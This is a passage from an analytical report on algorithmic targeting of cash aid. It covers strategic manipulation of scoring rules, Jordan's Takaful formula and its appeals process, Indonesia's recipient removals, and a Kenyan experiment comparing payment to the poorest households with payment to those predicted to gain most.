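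Björkegren and colleagues set the payments to match small loans from phone-based lenders in Kenya, which averaged about $4.80. Aid is usually worth more. Each of Togo's monthly payments was about three times as large, and GiveDirectly's payment in Bangladesh was about 60 times as large. In the model, multiplying every payment by ten makes people change their behaviour ten times as much. They also collect ten times as much for each unit of change, so overpayments grow a hundredfold while the intended payments grow tenfold. If an aid programme used a rule fitted to Nairobi's small rewards, the rule would therefore put too much weight on easily changed behaviour. The model's predictions also become less reliable further from the amounts tested.

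The participants were also unlike most aid applicants. They owned smartphones, while most rural women in Togo owned no phone. They could travel to a research centre in Nairobi, and they received a new challenge every week with an explanation. People in a real programme would have months to learn from neighbours and might find tricks that nobody discovers in a week.

A more basic difference is that lenders reward people for looking well off, while aid programmes reward them for looking poor. If phone use rises with income, an aid formula would mostly reward people for using their phones less. The experiment provides little evidence on this because most of its rewards were for doing more of something. Participants seemed to respond less to deductions, but the researchers assigned few of them. Aid applicants might also find it easier to move their calls than to give them up. Togo's model scored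 each SIM card separately, so someone could make calls on a card they had not registered for aid.

If people did give up calls, the loss would be real, and a trader who stopped phoning customers could lose more than she realised. The strategy-robust method minimises only errors in payments, so it does not count such losses. When households A and B both had a cost of 0.5, each spent effort worth 4 to move up by 4 units, and their ranking did not change. A simulation in the 2026 appendix, where everyone is equally good at manipulation, gives the same result. As changing behaviour becomes easier, the rule stays just as accurate while people waste more effort.

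An agency could include the burden of this effort in what it minimises. It would then put even less weight on behaviour that people value, such as calling relatives, and its payments would become more equal. Giving a false answer may take negligible effort, as when a family puts its television in a box. The method would still apply in principle, because the agency needs to know only how much the recorded answer changes when money depends on it.

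### When the answer is yes or no

Payments in Nairobi rose gradually with the score, but most aid programmes have a cutoff, which gives families just on the wrong side of it a strong reason to change their answers and families far from it none. Strategic classification, a branch of computer science, studies decisions like these, where people know the rule and can change what it measures. The 2025 manuscript traces the idea to work by Brückner and Scheffer in 2011 and by Hardt and colleagues in 2016. Hardt and colleagues proved that finding a nearly optimal rule is in general computationally intractable, but they gave an efficient method that works under certain assumptions about how hard it is for people to change what the rule measures.

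Households A and B show why a stricter cutoff may not help. Suppose every household recorded at 12 or more receives a benefit worth 4. B already qualifies. A needs two more units, which cost it ½ × 0.5 × 2² = 1, so it makes the change and qualifies too. The programme could exclude A by raising the cutoff to just over 14, where qualifying would cost A slightly more than the benefit is worth. But B would then also need two more units, at a cost of about 10, so the stricter cutoff would exclude both households, including B, which the programme is meant to help.

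If B's cost were also 0.5, the higher cutoff would select correctly, but B would have to give up about a quarter of its benefit to qualify for something it already deserved. A family like B that answered honestly would be excluded. For aid, this is a serious objection to any rule that corrects for expected manipulation, because such a rule treats an honest answer as though the household had adjusted it.

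### When manipulation reveals need

Manipulation can also make a rule more accurate. If household B, the needier one, found manipulation easier, it would move from 12 to 16 while A moved only from 10 to 10.4. The gap between them would widen from 2 units to 5.6, making them easier to tell apart. Economists have long studied burdensome actions as signals of this kind. A person with no job, for example, may find it easier than a busy shopkeeper to spend a morning queueing for a small payment.

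The 2026 appendix simulates both cases. An ordinary rule had a squared error of 24.6 before anyone manipulated it. When the people who should receive more found manipulation easier, its error fell to 20.5 in use, and a robust rule that accounted for this pattern had an error of 10.4. When they found it harder, the ordinary rule's error rose to 80.1, and the robust rule's was 29.5.

In the first case, the robust rule relies more on manipulation, so an agency that wrongly assumed needy people were better at it could do a lot of damage. The Nairobi study does not report whether poorer participants found it easier to change their behaviour, but technically skilled participants had a small advantage, which hints that poorer ones found it harder. This also seems more likely in existing aid programmes, because the poorest families have little to hide and are probably less likely to know an official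 who would lower their score.

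## Jordan and Indonesia: objecting to a score

Unlike the phone users in Nairobi, families that applied for Jordan's main cash programme could not read the rule that scored them or try it out on a calculator. More than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places in the first half of 2022, and by October the government had received about 100,000 appeals. In 2025 Indonesia's government removed about 1.9 million households from its largest family cash programme, which set off protests. Families in both countries wanted to know why they had been rejected or removed and whether anyone could change the result.

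### From application to ranking

Jordan launched its cash transfer programme in May 2019 as Takaful, which roughly means "solidarity", and renamed it the Unified Cash Transfer in 2022. The payments were meant to ease the hardship caused by fuel subsidy cuts and tax rises, which the government had made under agreements with the International Monetary Fund. The World Bank provided loans and technical help. The National Aid Fund, a government agency, runs the programme and pays at least 40 dinars ($56) a month, with more for larger families.

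The Fund fills in 70–80% of each application from a registry that links records from 37 government agencies, such as those on vehicles, businesses and employment. The head of the household supplies the rest, including informal earnings and living expenses.

Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) describes a two-stage screening. The Fund first rejects households with a head who is not a Jordanian citizen or who works for the state or the army. It also rejects anyone with a car less than five years old or a business worth 3,000 dinars ($4,231) or more. It then ranks the remaining households with a formula that the Fund says uses 57 indicators, and pays the poorest first until the places run out.

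Janz and Nimeh (2025), in *Harnessing Administrative Data for Impact*, worked with the Fund's records and give the ranking rule exactly. Each household's score is

max(predicted income, reported income) / household size.

The predicted income comes from a PMT fitted to a 2017–18 survey. In 2022 the cutoff was 119.2 dinars per person a month. The Fund had planned a cutoff of 123 but lowered it, partly because money was short.

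The cutoff was above the official poverty line, which was 99.9 dinars in 2018. A family could therefore qualify if the formula put it below the poverty line, it reported no higher income and it passed the filters. Yet the International Labour Organization found that Jordan's social assistance schemes together reached less than a third of the officially poor. This was partly because of a tight budget, but many poor families must also have been refused because the formula or a filter made them look better off, or must never have applied.

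### The investigation

Human Rights Watch conducted 70 interviews between October 2021 and April 2023, including 36 with people who had applied for Takaful. It also read World Bank documents and 395 posts and comments from two Facebook groups. Neither the interviews nor the posts were representative, so the investigation can't show how often the formula was wrong. Most of the rejected applicants could only guess what had counted against them.

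Many people who were refused aid suspected that their cars were the reason. In Burbaita, a poor village in the south, a woman named Mariam said "the car destroyed us". Her family used it to fetch water and sometimes could not afford the diesel. The owner of a forty-year-old car in the same village was also refused. *How Flawed Policies Lead to Flawed Technology* (Braunschweiger, 2023), an interview with the investigation's lead researcher, reports that some people kept cars they no longer drove because they couldn't afford the paperwork for a sale.

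Small businesses posed a similar problem. A man who had lost his job at a petrol station bought a village shop selling snacks and car accessories. He barely made a profit, and the programme rejected him twice. A tailor in Amman who had borrowed 12,000 dinars to cover his bills thought he had lost his support because of his struggling shop.

The formula also treats high electricity and water use as a sign of wealth. Human Rights Watch cites a survey in Amman in which almost 75% of low-to-middle-income households lived in badly insulated flats, which cost more to heat. Nearly everyone it asked about electricity used 500 to 600 kilowatt-hours a month, compared with a median of 300.

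The application form led some people to report income they didn't have. Applicants and the shop workers who helped them said the website rejected any form on which expenses exceeded income, but the Fund said it allowed expenses up to about 20% higher than income. Ten applicants had changed their figures to get their forms accepted. One of them, a laid-off pharmacist's assistant with a wife and four children, entered a false income of 300 dinars.

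This could matter because the score uses reported income whenever it is higher than the prediction. For a family of six, 300 dinars is 50 per person, so that entry alone would not have disqualified him under the 2022 rule. A person living alone who made the same entry would have scored 300, well over the cutoff. Reported income determined the ranking for 31,954 households in Janz and Nimeh's data, about 13% of those remaining at that stage of their cleaning.

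Jordanian women with foreign husbands can't normally pass on their citizenship, and the formula counts only Jordanian members of a household. The Fund therefore treated a woman with a Syrian husband and three children as living alone. Her family received emergency payments in 2020, under looser rules, but was not eligible later.

Families that missed out got a text message or a notice on the website telling them they were "not among the poorest".

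### What the Fund and the World Bank replied

The Fund told Human Rights Watch that its indicators measure poverty in several dimensions and that only newer cars and larger businesses exclude a family by themselves. About 25% of recipients owned cars. The Fund said it had limited the expenses applicants could declare because an audit had found many claiming no income but high spending. People who struggled with the website could apply at 68 branches, 290 registration centres or a mobile unit. Families without a Jordanian national ID could turn to an Islamic charity fund, which helps few people. The Fund refused to release the full list of indicators or their weights, saying they were for internal use and "constantly changing".

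The World Bank replied that Takaful was among Jordan's most redistributive and cost-effective programmes, and one of several steps towards social protection for everyone, as far as the country could afford it. It said that technology can help deliver aid but can't replace contact between institutions and people, and that countries with more developed registries and payment systems had generally delivered emergency aid more effectively. Of the $1.014 billion in the pandemic project that helped expand Takaful, 99.7% went to recipients. The Bank acknowledged that people paid fees to withdraw their money and said it was looking for a remedy. It was also helping the Fund refine the formula, and expected to publish an evaluation in July 2023.

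In an undated fact sheet, the World Bank estimates that the programme cut poverty by 1.4 percentage points in 2021, more than any other item in the budget. That is a good argument for the spending, but it is not evidence against the families' complaint, because a programme can reduce poverty more per dinar than the alternatives and still refuse many poor people for bad reasons.

Human Rights Watch objects more broadly to the state ranking poor families at all. It recommends benefits for everyone in certain groups, such as children and pensioners. Hiba Zayadin, who worked on the investigation, argues in the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Poor Enough for the Algorithm?* that even a technically perfect algorithm would do harm if the policy behind it were flawed. With 400,000 households applying for 120,000 places, even a perfect ranking would have left 280,000 without one.

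### The weights come out

The biggest change since 2023 is that outsiders can now see a version of the formula. An appendix to Janz and Nimeh's paper lists 44 weights and eleven exclusion filters, and the formula is an ordinary weighted sum. Secrecy had misled critics as well as applicants. When Human Rights Watch had earlier shown the government's description to Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, Hanna thought it sounded like a neural network.

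The size of the weights suggests that the formula predicts the logarithm of consumption per head, the usual choice. If so, each trait changes predicted consumption by a percentage, as follows.

| Trait | Change in predicted income |
|---|---|
| One car, 6 years old | +71% |
| One car, 20 years old | +29% |
| One car, 40 years old | about +13% |
| One cargo vehicle, taxi or bus | +20% |
| Electricity and water bills twice as high | about +11% |
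| Head of household disabled or chronically ill | −0.6% |
| Household of five counted as one person | +67% |

*Calculated from the printed weights. The bill figure assumes that the weight applies to the logarithm of the bill, and the last row uses only the weights for household size.*

The people in Burbaita were right that an old car counted against them. The formula partly offsets this by lowering predictions for rural households in their governorate by 25% compared with urban ones in Amman, but their neighbours without cars get the same reduction. Poor families with cars are in much the same position as poor Kenyan households with electricity.

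The weights also cast doubt on the Fund's statement to Human Rights Watch that a household headed by a woman was more likely to qualify than an otherwise identical one headed by a man. The printed formula adds 0.1245 to the score for a female head and subtracts a smaller amount if she is widowed, divorced or has never married. If these weights are added together, as the layout suggests, the formula predicts a higher income for every kind of female-headed household, by between 2% and 13%. The table could also mean that each marital status has its own separate weight, in which case widowed, divorced and never-married women get lower predictions. But on either reading, a married woman who heads a household gets the full 13% increase, and this may well apply to a woman with a foreign husband. The Fund may have changed the weights by 2023, or its description may have been wrong.

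The filters also affected many people. Janz and Nimeh removed 50,162 households, about a sixth of those left in their data at that point, because of a filter. Some filters, such as the one for families with a maid, are hard to object to, but others are cruder. One rules out any household whose head belongs to a professional union, such as a nurse or engineer, even if that person is out of work.

The programme has also grown. Zawya reports that 198,868 households received the Unified Cash Transfer in 2025, compared with about 120,000 in 2022, although part of the increase came from recipients the Fund moved over from an older programme. Across all its monthly cash programmes, the Fund supported about 220,000 households in 2023 and 248,912 in 2025. The World Bank's *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program* (2024) still called the scheme a "shining example".

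### Indonesia's removals

Indonesia's Family Hope Programme (PKH) pays about 10 million families who meet conditions such as sending their children to school. In September 2025, Indonesian media reported that 45% of social assistance recipients might be the wrong people, and that 1.9 million households had received benefits they weren't eligible for. Officials began checking 12 million recipients and removing those they judged ineligible. McCarthy (2026), in *Who gets help and why?*, describes waves of protests and complaints, especially from people who believed they had lost their payments because of a system error or a false accusation.

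The two figures don't fit together well. If 45% of 12 million recipients had been ineligible, the government would have had to remove 5.4 million, not 1.9 million, which is about 16%. Perhaps the 45% covered other kinds of aid or used a different test of who deserved it. Families had little information for judging whether their removal was fair.

McCarthy explains that such programmes score households with PMTs and large registries, but does not describe the ranking behind the 2025 removals or any way for a family to get back on the list. McCarthy and colleagues also compared the programme's recipients with villagers' own rankings of who was poor. In one case study, the programme reached 44% of the households that villagers considered poor, and villagers thought 23% of recipients were no longer poor. In another, the figures were 23% and 44%.

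Taking people off the list would do little for the families it had missed. For every 100 poor households in the second of these places, the programme pays 23, along with about 18 households that aren't poor. If officials replaced all 18 with poor households, 59 poor households would still get nothing. In the first of the two places, 43 would still get nothing. These figures depend on the villagers' judgement, which in Bangladesh was a poor guide to consumption.

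### Notice and a reason

A family that depends on a payment needs to know before it stops. In Jordan, new applicants got a message, but some existing recipients seem to have found out when the money didn't arrive. The World Bank told Human Rights Watch that the Fund was looking for ways to tell people before their payments ended, which implies that it had not always done so. In the two Facebook groups, 50 of the 395 posts and comments came from people who had lost the benefit, and many of them didn't know why. McCarthy doesn't say whether Indonesian families got any warning. In the villages McCarthy studied, local leaders received lists of recipients that others had drawn up, and some avoided blame by saying they weren't responsible for the lists.

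"Not among the poorest" is barely a reason, since it only restates the result of the ranking. According to the World Bank's fact sheet, applicants can see their score and the reasons for their exclusion. This seems inconsistent with the experience of Fatima, a widow in Amman, who appealed online after the programme rejected her. The Fund upheld its decision without explaining it. She suspected she was rejected because she had married an Egyptian, but had no way to find out. The Bank may have been describing a later version of the website, or one that shows a reason only when a filter applies.

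A useful notice would not be hard to write. It could state that the formula predicted 144 dinars per person for the family, that the cutoff was 119.2, and that the prediction would have been 112 without the twenty-year-old car in the family's record. Because the formula is a weighted sum, this explanation takes one line of arithmetic. The complex models tested in Costa Rica need a separate tool to produce explanations like this.

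Janz and Nimeh found that the data they received from the Fund's contractor included the predicted income and some broad categories, but not all the answers used to predict it. They recommend storing the raw data from every round. Without it, an official reviewing an old refusal might be able to see the score but not where it came from.

### Correcting a wrong entry

Jordan let people correct their data online, by phone or at a branch, but many were unaware of this. In a 2020 survey by the National Aid Fund and UNICEF, 75% of applicants didn't know they could give feedback or complain about registration, and 67% had never heard of the helpline. The Fund's *Stakeholder Engagement Plan* (2025) describes a small consultation from the same year, in which seven of eight recipients had used the call centre but only two knew about the online complaint form.

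People who tried to complain often had trouble getting through. One man travelled about ninety minutes to an office in Madaba to ask why his payments had stopped, found dozens of people ahead of him and went home. The call centre had 13 operators for almost 30,000 calls a month, or about 2,300 each. The Fund told Human Rights Watch it had responded to 98% of grievances, and its 2025 annual report, according to Zawya, says it fully addressed every complaint. Neither figure measures how many decisions changed, and a message repeating the refusal could count as a response.

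Some errors start in other agencies' records. One woman's brother had sold his car, but it was still registered in his name. The Fund's entry matched the vehicle register, so he would have to get the register changed before the Fund could do anything.

Indonesia checked 12 million recipients to correct its list, but officials chose what to correct. A family that had never been on the list gained nothing directly from the check.

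### Appealing against a correct entry

Correcting errors in a family's record doesn't help when the record is accurate but the formula still overestimates the family's income. Suppose two Jordanian families each live on 90 dinars a head, and the formula predicts 130 for both (the incomes are invented). Both records show a ten-year-old car. One family sold its car last year, and once the Fund deletes the entry, its prediction falls to about 84 and it qualifies. The other family still has its car but can't afford fuel. Its record is accurate, so its prediction stays at 130, although it is just as poor as the first family.

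The second kind of mistake is probably very common. In Kenya and Jamaica, PMTs missed about 40% of the poor in tests where trained interviewers had recorded the answers. Better records would not have helped most of those families, who would have needed an appeal that could consider evidence outside the formula, such as debts or unpaid rent, and overrule the prediction.

Jordan seems to have offered very little of this. The World Bank describes the complaints process as being for applicants who think their data are incorrect. The Fund visits homes, and told Human Rights Watch that it considers extra support if a visit turns up new evidence of severe poverty. But Janz and Nimeh report that staff visit eligible households and often skip ineligible ones, at least those far from the cutoff. A visit is therefore more likely to catch a family that looks poorer than it is than to help one that looks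 richer than it is.

Giving officials the power to overrule the formula could favour people who are confident and live near an office, or who know somebody there. Of the 14 people who told Human Rights Watch that they distrusted the selection, nine already believed that connections mattered, although the investigators could not confirm this. The existing visits also involved some odd judgements. On a video call, an interviewer asked one couple to point the camera at "something messy" to show that they were in need.

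Places are also limited. If the budget is fixed, every successful appeal takes money from someone else, unless the Fund has held some back. In Indonesian villages, McCarthy found local leaders informally redistributing some of the aid to calm resentment among those left out. This may well reach families the formula missed, but they have no right to it and can't appeal if the leader passes them over.

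### Outside audit

An individual appeal cannot show whether a formula misses one kind of poor family more than another. Somebody has to compare the formula's predictions with the actual living standards of a sample of households and publish the results. Human Rights Watch asked Jordan to release the weights, the error rates and the 2017–18 survey. In Kenya, an ombudsman forced the authority to name the variables in its premium formula, and reporters then used the country's survey to rebuild the formula.

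Janz and Nimeh's study is the closest to an outside audit of Jordan's programme. They had the Fund's cooperation but criticise its methods. They recommend ranking on the prediction alone, without the switch to reported income, and using fewer filters, because the extra layers make decisions harder to follow. But they mainly studied what the payments did for recipients. The registry contains predicted and reported incomes but no surveyed consumption, so it can't be used to measure what share of the poor the formula misses.

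The evaluation that the World Bank expected to publish in July 2023 could have answered that. In summer 2024 the government was still revising the formula. Jordan has since begun a new $400 million programme with the Bank, which includes temporary arrangements for handling complaints and a new national registry due by June 2026, according to Ammon News' *World Bank disburses $111mln to Jordan's Social Protection Program*. The registry may correct some wrong entries, but it will not by itself let anyone challenge a wrong prediction.

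In Indonesia, McCarthy's village rankings are independent evidence about whom the programme reached, but not an audit of the 1.9 million removals. An audit would require visiting a random sample of the removed households to find out how many were poor.

### Whether to publish the weights

Families can't argue with a formula they haven't seen, but administrators worry that showing it to them would lead them to game it. Janz and Nimeh consider active manipulation around Jordan's cutoff "practically impossible" because households don't know the weights or the exact rules. Their estimates of the programme's effects depend on this, because they compare families just above and just below the cutoff. They could not check for manipulation by looking for scores bunched near the cutoff, as researchers had in Colombia, because they had dropped many households close to it while cleaning the data.

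People in Burbaita didn't know the weights, but they had worked out that a car counted against them, and some put theirs in somebody else's name. One community activist had six or seven of his neighbours' cars registered to him. Janz and Nimeh estimate that, by February 2024, recipients near the cutoff were about 8 percentage points less likely to have a car on record than similar families who weren't paid. Some recipients may have sold their cars or transferred them on paper, but the gap could also come from other families buying cars, which Janz and Nimeh think explains part of the fall in recipients' assets.

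Secrecy therefore doesn't prevent crude manipulation, though it probably makes precise manipulation harder. Nobody knows how much accuracy Jordan would lose by publishing. In Nairobi, disclosure raised the error of an ordinary rule by 23%, but that rule relied on phone habits, which are easier to change than most of what Jordan measures. Many of Jordan's inputs come from government records, and a family can't easily change its land title or governorate. Self-reported income is easier to misstate, and applicants already know that a lower figure helps them.

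The Fund could also show each family its own record and the entries that most raised its score, instead of the whole formula. Even with the printed table, a family could not calculate its full score, because the table leaves out the starting value to which the weights are added.

The Fund says it refused because the weights keep changing, but that is a better argument for publishing the old weights. Nobody can game a formula that is no longer in use, and a family denied aid in 2022 needs that year's formula to find out why.

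## Kenya: whether the poorest households gain most from cash

Families who were refused aid in Jordan complained that the programme had misjudged how poor they were. But even a programme that measured poverty perfectly might not do the most good, because some families gain more from a payment than others. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) compared two rules for giving out cash in rural Kenya. One paid the households that a model predicted to be poorest, and the other paid those it predicted to gain most. They concluded that paying just the poorest made sense only for someone with "extremely redistributive" preferences. The detailed figures are in the working paper (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022).

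### The experiment

GiveDirectly, the charity that also worked in Togo and Bangladesh, made the payments in Siaya County in western Kenya, starting in 2014. Niehaus co-founded the charity and was on its board when the working paper appeared. In the villages it paid, all households with thatched roofs qualified, 35–40% of the total. Each household, regardless of size, received about $1,000 in three instalments over eight months, which was about 75% of an average household's annual spending.

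The researchers randomly chose which of 653 villages would get the payments. Interviewers surveyed households beforehand and again 9 to 31 months after payments were due to start in their village, with the timing also random. The analysis covers the consumption, assets, income and food security of 4,749 households with thatched roofs, in both paid and unpaid villages.

### Predicting a gain

A PMT predicts what a household consumes, which a survey can measure. A household's gain, or treatment effect, is the difference between what it would consume with the payment and without it. Nobody can observe both for the same household, so no survey records individual treatment effects that a model could be trained to predict.

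A randomised experiment avoids this problem by comparing similar households. If households with livestock consume $3,400 a year in paid villages and $3,000 in unpaid ones, the payment raised consumption by about $400 for households of that kind. With 16 traits there are too many combinations to compare one by one, so Haushofer and colleagues used generalised random forests. This method builds many decision trees, each of which splits households into groups by their traits. The splits are chosen to separate households with a large difference in consumption between paid and unpaid villages from those with a small one. A household's predicted gain is an average of the differences among households that the trees grouped with it.

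The researchers used the same 16 traits, such as household size, livestock and whether the household had an elderly member, to predict how poor each household would be without the payment. They divided the households into five groups and made the predictions for each group with models trained on the other four. For each outcome, they then listed the half of households predicted to be poorest per person and the half predicted to gain most.

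To check the lists, they measured how much the households on each had actually gained, again by comparing paid with unpaid villages.

| | Consumption | Assets | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest half: level per person without payment | $503 | $53 | $170 |
| Highest-gain half: level per person without payment | $911 | $336 | $323 |
| Poorest half: gain per household | $247 | $154 | $79 |
| Highest-gain half: gain per household | $405 | $188 | $94 |
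| Share of each half that is also in the other | 26% | 26% | 45% |

*Apparently in dollars adjusted for local prices, and per year for consumption and income. In such dollars, each household received $1,871.*

For consumption, 26% of the poorest half of households were also in the half that gained most, compared with the 50% expected if gains were unrelated to poverty. Out of 100 households, about 13 were in both halves, 37 were only in the poorest half, 37 were only in the highest-gain half, and 13 were in neither. Paying 1,000 households from the highest-gain half instead of the poorest half would add about $159,000 more to their combined yearly consumption, $34,000 more to their assets and $15,000 more to their yearly income.

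Only the consumption result has much statistical support. The researchers could reject the hypothesis that every household gained the same amount in consumption, but not in assets or income. The half of households that the model picked for the largest asset gains gained $188, and the other half must have gained about $176, since the average was $182. Even for consumption, the margin of error on the difference between the highest-gain half and the poorest half runs from $268 in favour of the highest-gain half to $31 in favour of the poorest.

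The result for food depends on the measure. The two halves gained equally on an index of how often people had gone without, for example by skipping meals, but the highest-gain half gained about twice as much in the total value of food consumed. Haushofer and colleagues prefer the total because a fixed payment improves each person's meals less in a large family. An agency that wants nobody to skip a meal might reasonably prefer the index.

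### A widow and a trader

Suppose a programme has one payment left and two applicants, who each live alone. One is a widow who lives on $400 a year, and the other is a trader who lives on $900. The payment would raise the widow's yearly earnings by $200 and the trader's by $300. The programme would choose the widow if it ranked applicants by poverty, and the trader if it ranked them by how much they would gain.

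Which choice does more good depends on the welfare weight, which is how much an extra dollar for one person counts compared with one for another. On the scale Dietrich and colleagues used for Malawi and Tanzania, an extra dollar for the widow counts (900 / 400)^ρ times as much as one for the trader.

| ρ | Weight on the widow's dollar | Value of paying the widow | Value of paying the trader |
|---|---|---|---|
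| 0 | 1 | 200 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 300 | 300 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 450 | 300 |
| 3 | 11.4 | 2,278 | 300 |

The trader gains 1.5 times as much as the widow, so the widow should get the payment if a dollar gained by her counts more than 1.5 times as much as a dollar gained by the trader. The table keeps these weights fixed, although in principle they should fall a little as each person gets richer. Data about the two applicants cannot determine what the weights should be.

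### How strong the preference for the poor must be

Haushofer and colleagues use a gamble to express how much more a person values the first dollars than the last. Someone who values every dollar equally would accept $50 for certain in place of an even chance of $0 or $100, while someone who values the first dollars more would accept less. In an earlier laboratory study in Nairobi, participants' choices implied a figure of about $49. Paying the poorest half became the better of the two rules only when the figure fell to $36 for consumption and income, and $38 for assets.

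The averages in the table suggest that a milder preference would be enough to favour the poorest half. For consumption, the highest-gain half gained 1.64 times as much as the poorest half, so the poorest half should get the money if a dollar gained there counts more than 1.64 times as much as a dollar gained in the highest-gain half. Given the two halves' consumption per person, this requires a ρ of about 0.8. The required ρ is about 0.3 for income and about 0.1 for assets. The ρ of 3 from the Bangladesh comparison is well above all three values, so it would favour the poorest half.

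This check is crude because it ignores differences between households within each half. Haushofer and colleagues also report broadly similar results with weights of this type. But part of the gap may come from whether consumption is measured yearly or monthly. In their main calculation, the weight falls by a fixed percentage for each extra dollar a person has, about 1.2% at the break-even point for consumption. Applied to yearly consumption, that would make a dollar count more than 100 times as much in the poorest half as in the highest-gain half. Applied to monthly consumption, it would count only about 1.5 times as much, which few people would call extreme. So the finding that the two lists differ seems more secure than the claim that only extreme preferences justify paying the poorest.

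A programme can also multiply each household's predicted gain by its weight and pay those with the highest results, instead of choosing between the two lists. With the strongest preference for the poor that the researchers tried, equivalent to accepting $33 in the gamble, 36% of the recipients chosen this way were in the poorest half by consumption, 51% by assets and 59% by income.

### Opportunity and need

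Household size was by far the best predictor of both poverty and gains. In this sample, larger households were better off per person and gained more, perhaps because one member could try a risky venture while the others supported the household. The households that gained most had more working-age adults, while the poorest more often had a young or old head.

The households that gained most were more likely to have received a loan in the previous year, and more likely to have been refused one, which suggests they already had uses for the money. The same households tended to gain in consumption, assets and income from the first months. If they had simply been more willing to save, their consumption should have lagged at first while their assets grew.

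A model that predicts gains may therefore mostly select people with opportunities. An elderly widow who can't work probably won't turn $1,000 into a business, but that is little reason to think she needs it less. Haushofer and colleagues found that widows' households and those with few working-age adults seemed to gain less, and they warn that allocating cash by predicted gain could deepen existing inequalities. For example, if shopkeepers refuse to trade with a minority, cash will raise that minority's incomes less, and this rule will then give them less cash.

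The researchers suggest that poorer households may need support for longer, or other help that removes whatever is holding them back. That is sensible if the other help exists, but without it the rule only moves money away from people who have few ways to earn it.

Such a rule would also be harder to appeal against than the one in Jordan, where a family could at least argue that it was poor. A family refused because a model expected it to gain little would have to dispute a prediction about money it had never received.

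### Whether anyone can predict gains reliably

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that predicting gains is much harder than predicting need, and that nobody can check predictions of gains against data from before the programme. It adds that there can be strong moral reasons to put need first anyway.

Noise in the survey data can make poor households look as though they gain most from cash. Suppose the unpaid households of some type happen to report unusually low consumption. A simple model will predict that households of this type are very poor without the payment. It will also predict that they gain a lot from the payment, because the gain is calculated by subtracting the same low figure from the paid households' consumption.

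Haushofer and colleagues tested how much this matters by choosing recipients with three methods under a mild preference for the poor. The forecasts and results for consumption are below.

| Method | Predicted gain per household | Actual gain per household |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised random forests | $325 | $443 |
| LASSO | $498 | $355 |
| Ordinary regression | $816 | $354 |

An agency that used ordinary regression would have expected more than twice the gain it got and seen little conflict between paying the poorest households and paying those that gain most.

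Better methods may still fail when data are limited. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, examined five randomised trials, including one of large grants to very poor families in India. In most of the trials, people with the worst prospects tended to gain somewhat more, the opposite of the pattern in Kenya, though the estimates were imprecise. Ranking people by predicted gain clearly beat ranking them by need in only one trial, on class sizes in American schools. For the Indian grants, ranking by need did at least as well as ranking by predicted gain, even when gains to the poor were given no extra weight.

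Sharma and Wilder then gave the model information about how people had actually fared, which no agency could have in advance. With this information, ranking people by gains did better than ranking them by need in all five trials. Ranking by need usually came out ahead only if a person at the 75th percentile of need counted at least 4.5 times as much as a person at the 25th. The potential benefit of ranking by gains is therefore large, but the trials mostly lacked the data to achieve it.

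Giving cash to the poorest households does not always conflict with giving it to those who would gain most. Haushofer and colleagues cite a study of cash transfers in Niger that found no such trade-off, and in Togo the poorer recipients did not gain noticeably more or less than the others. They also cite research in Malawi, where village chiefs tended to give subsidised farm inputs to households that could make better use of them than those a PMT would have picked. When neighbours or chiefs choose recipients, some apparent errors may therefore be judgements about who will gain.

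### Gains that the study did not count

The model averaged each household's gains over 21 months. A family that spent the money on a child's schooling might show little gain in that time, while a trader who bought new stock would show one quickly. The ranking of households by gain could be different after ten years.

Which households gain most could also depend on the outcome measured. For *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?*, Walker, Shankar and colleagues (2025) collected data on more than 100,000 births to study how the same programme affected child survival. A rule that ranks households by gains in consumption does not count effects on child survival.

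The payments also helped people who didn't receive them. Earlier work on the programme estimated that each dollar paid raised local economic activity by about $2.50. The experiment could not show which kinds of recipient helped their neighbours most, so paying a trader might benefit the neighbours more or less than paying a widow.

*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* trains its rules to minimise poverty directly. It suggests combining this approach with predictions of how much families would gain, since some might need less help later if they received one large payment early.

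### Working out a programme's values from its list

The example of the widow and the trader can also show how much weight an existing programme implicitly gives to each person's gains. If the programme pays the widow although the trader would gain 1.5 times as much, its choice makes sense only if a dollar gained by the widow counts at least 1.5 times as much as a dollar gained by the trader. If the widow would have gained $350, paying her would not be evidence of favouring her, because she would have gained more than the trader.

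Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, apply this reasoning to thousands of households at once. They write the value of paying a household as

w × (b₁ × gain₁ + b₂ × gain₂ + … + a),

where w is the household's welfare weight, each b is the importance of one outcome, such as consumption or health, and a is the value of paying the household whatever happens afterwards. They first estimate the gains from a randomised experiment. Then they search for the weights that come closest to reproducing the programme's own ranking.

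The method was tested on PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor families on condition that they used schools and clinics. Its poverty score ranked indigenous households well above otherwise similar ones, but indigenous households also gained much more consumption from the payments. After allowing for these larger gains, the ranking implied a welfare weight about 16% lower for indigenous households than for others, despite the apparent favouritism.

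That last figure depends on the method. When Björkegren and colleagues measured consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, or used only the list of who was eligible instead of the full ranking, the implied weight slightly favoured indigenous households, though by much less than the ranking alone would suggest. Mexican residents surveyed in 2023 also gave indigenous households slightly more weight, as did the ranking the government introduced in 2003.

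The method can also work in reverse, producing a ranking from a chosen set of values. PROGRESA would have given indigenous households even higher priority if it had counted only gains in consumption, but it would have favoured smaller and better-off families if it had counted only school attendance. The choice of outcome can therefore change which households come first, even with the same data and welfare weights.

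To separate weights from gains, the method needs households that a programme's designers would consider equally deserving but that would gain different amounts. For example, Björkegren and colleagues assumed that PROGRESA's designers did not care how many women aged 20 to 34 a household had, although this number affected the household's gains. If the designers did care about such details, the estimated weights could be wrong.

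The weights also may not reflect what anyone intended. Officials built the score to identify families with low incomes, before the experiment had measured who gained. The method shows which values would justify their ranking, and they might have rejected those values if they had seen them. *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) therefore suggests checking a rule before it takes effect, and says that civil society groups could do this without officials' permission. These groups would still need the proposed ranking and an estimate of who gains, and governments that keep their formulas secret do not provide even the ranking.

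## Thirty-four countries: what changes when the model minimises poverty itself

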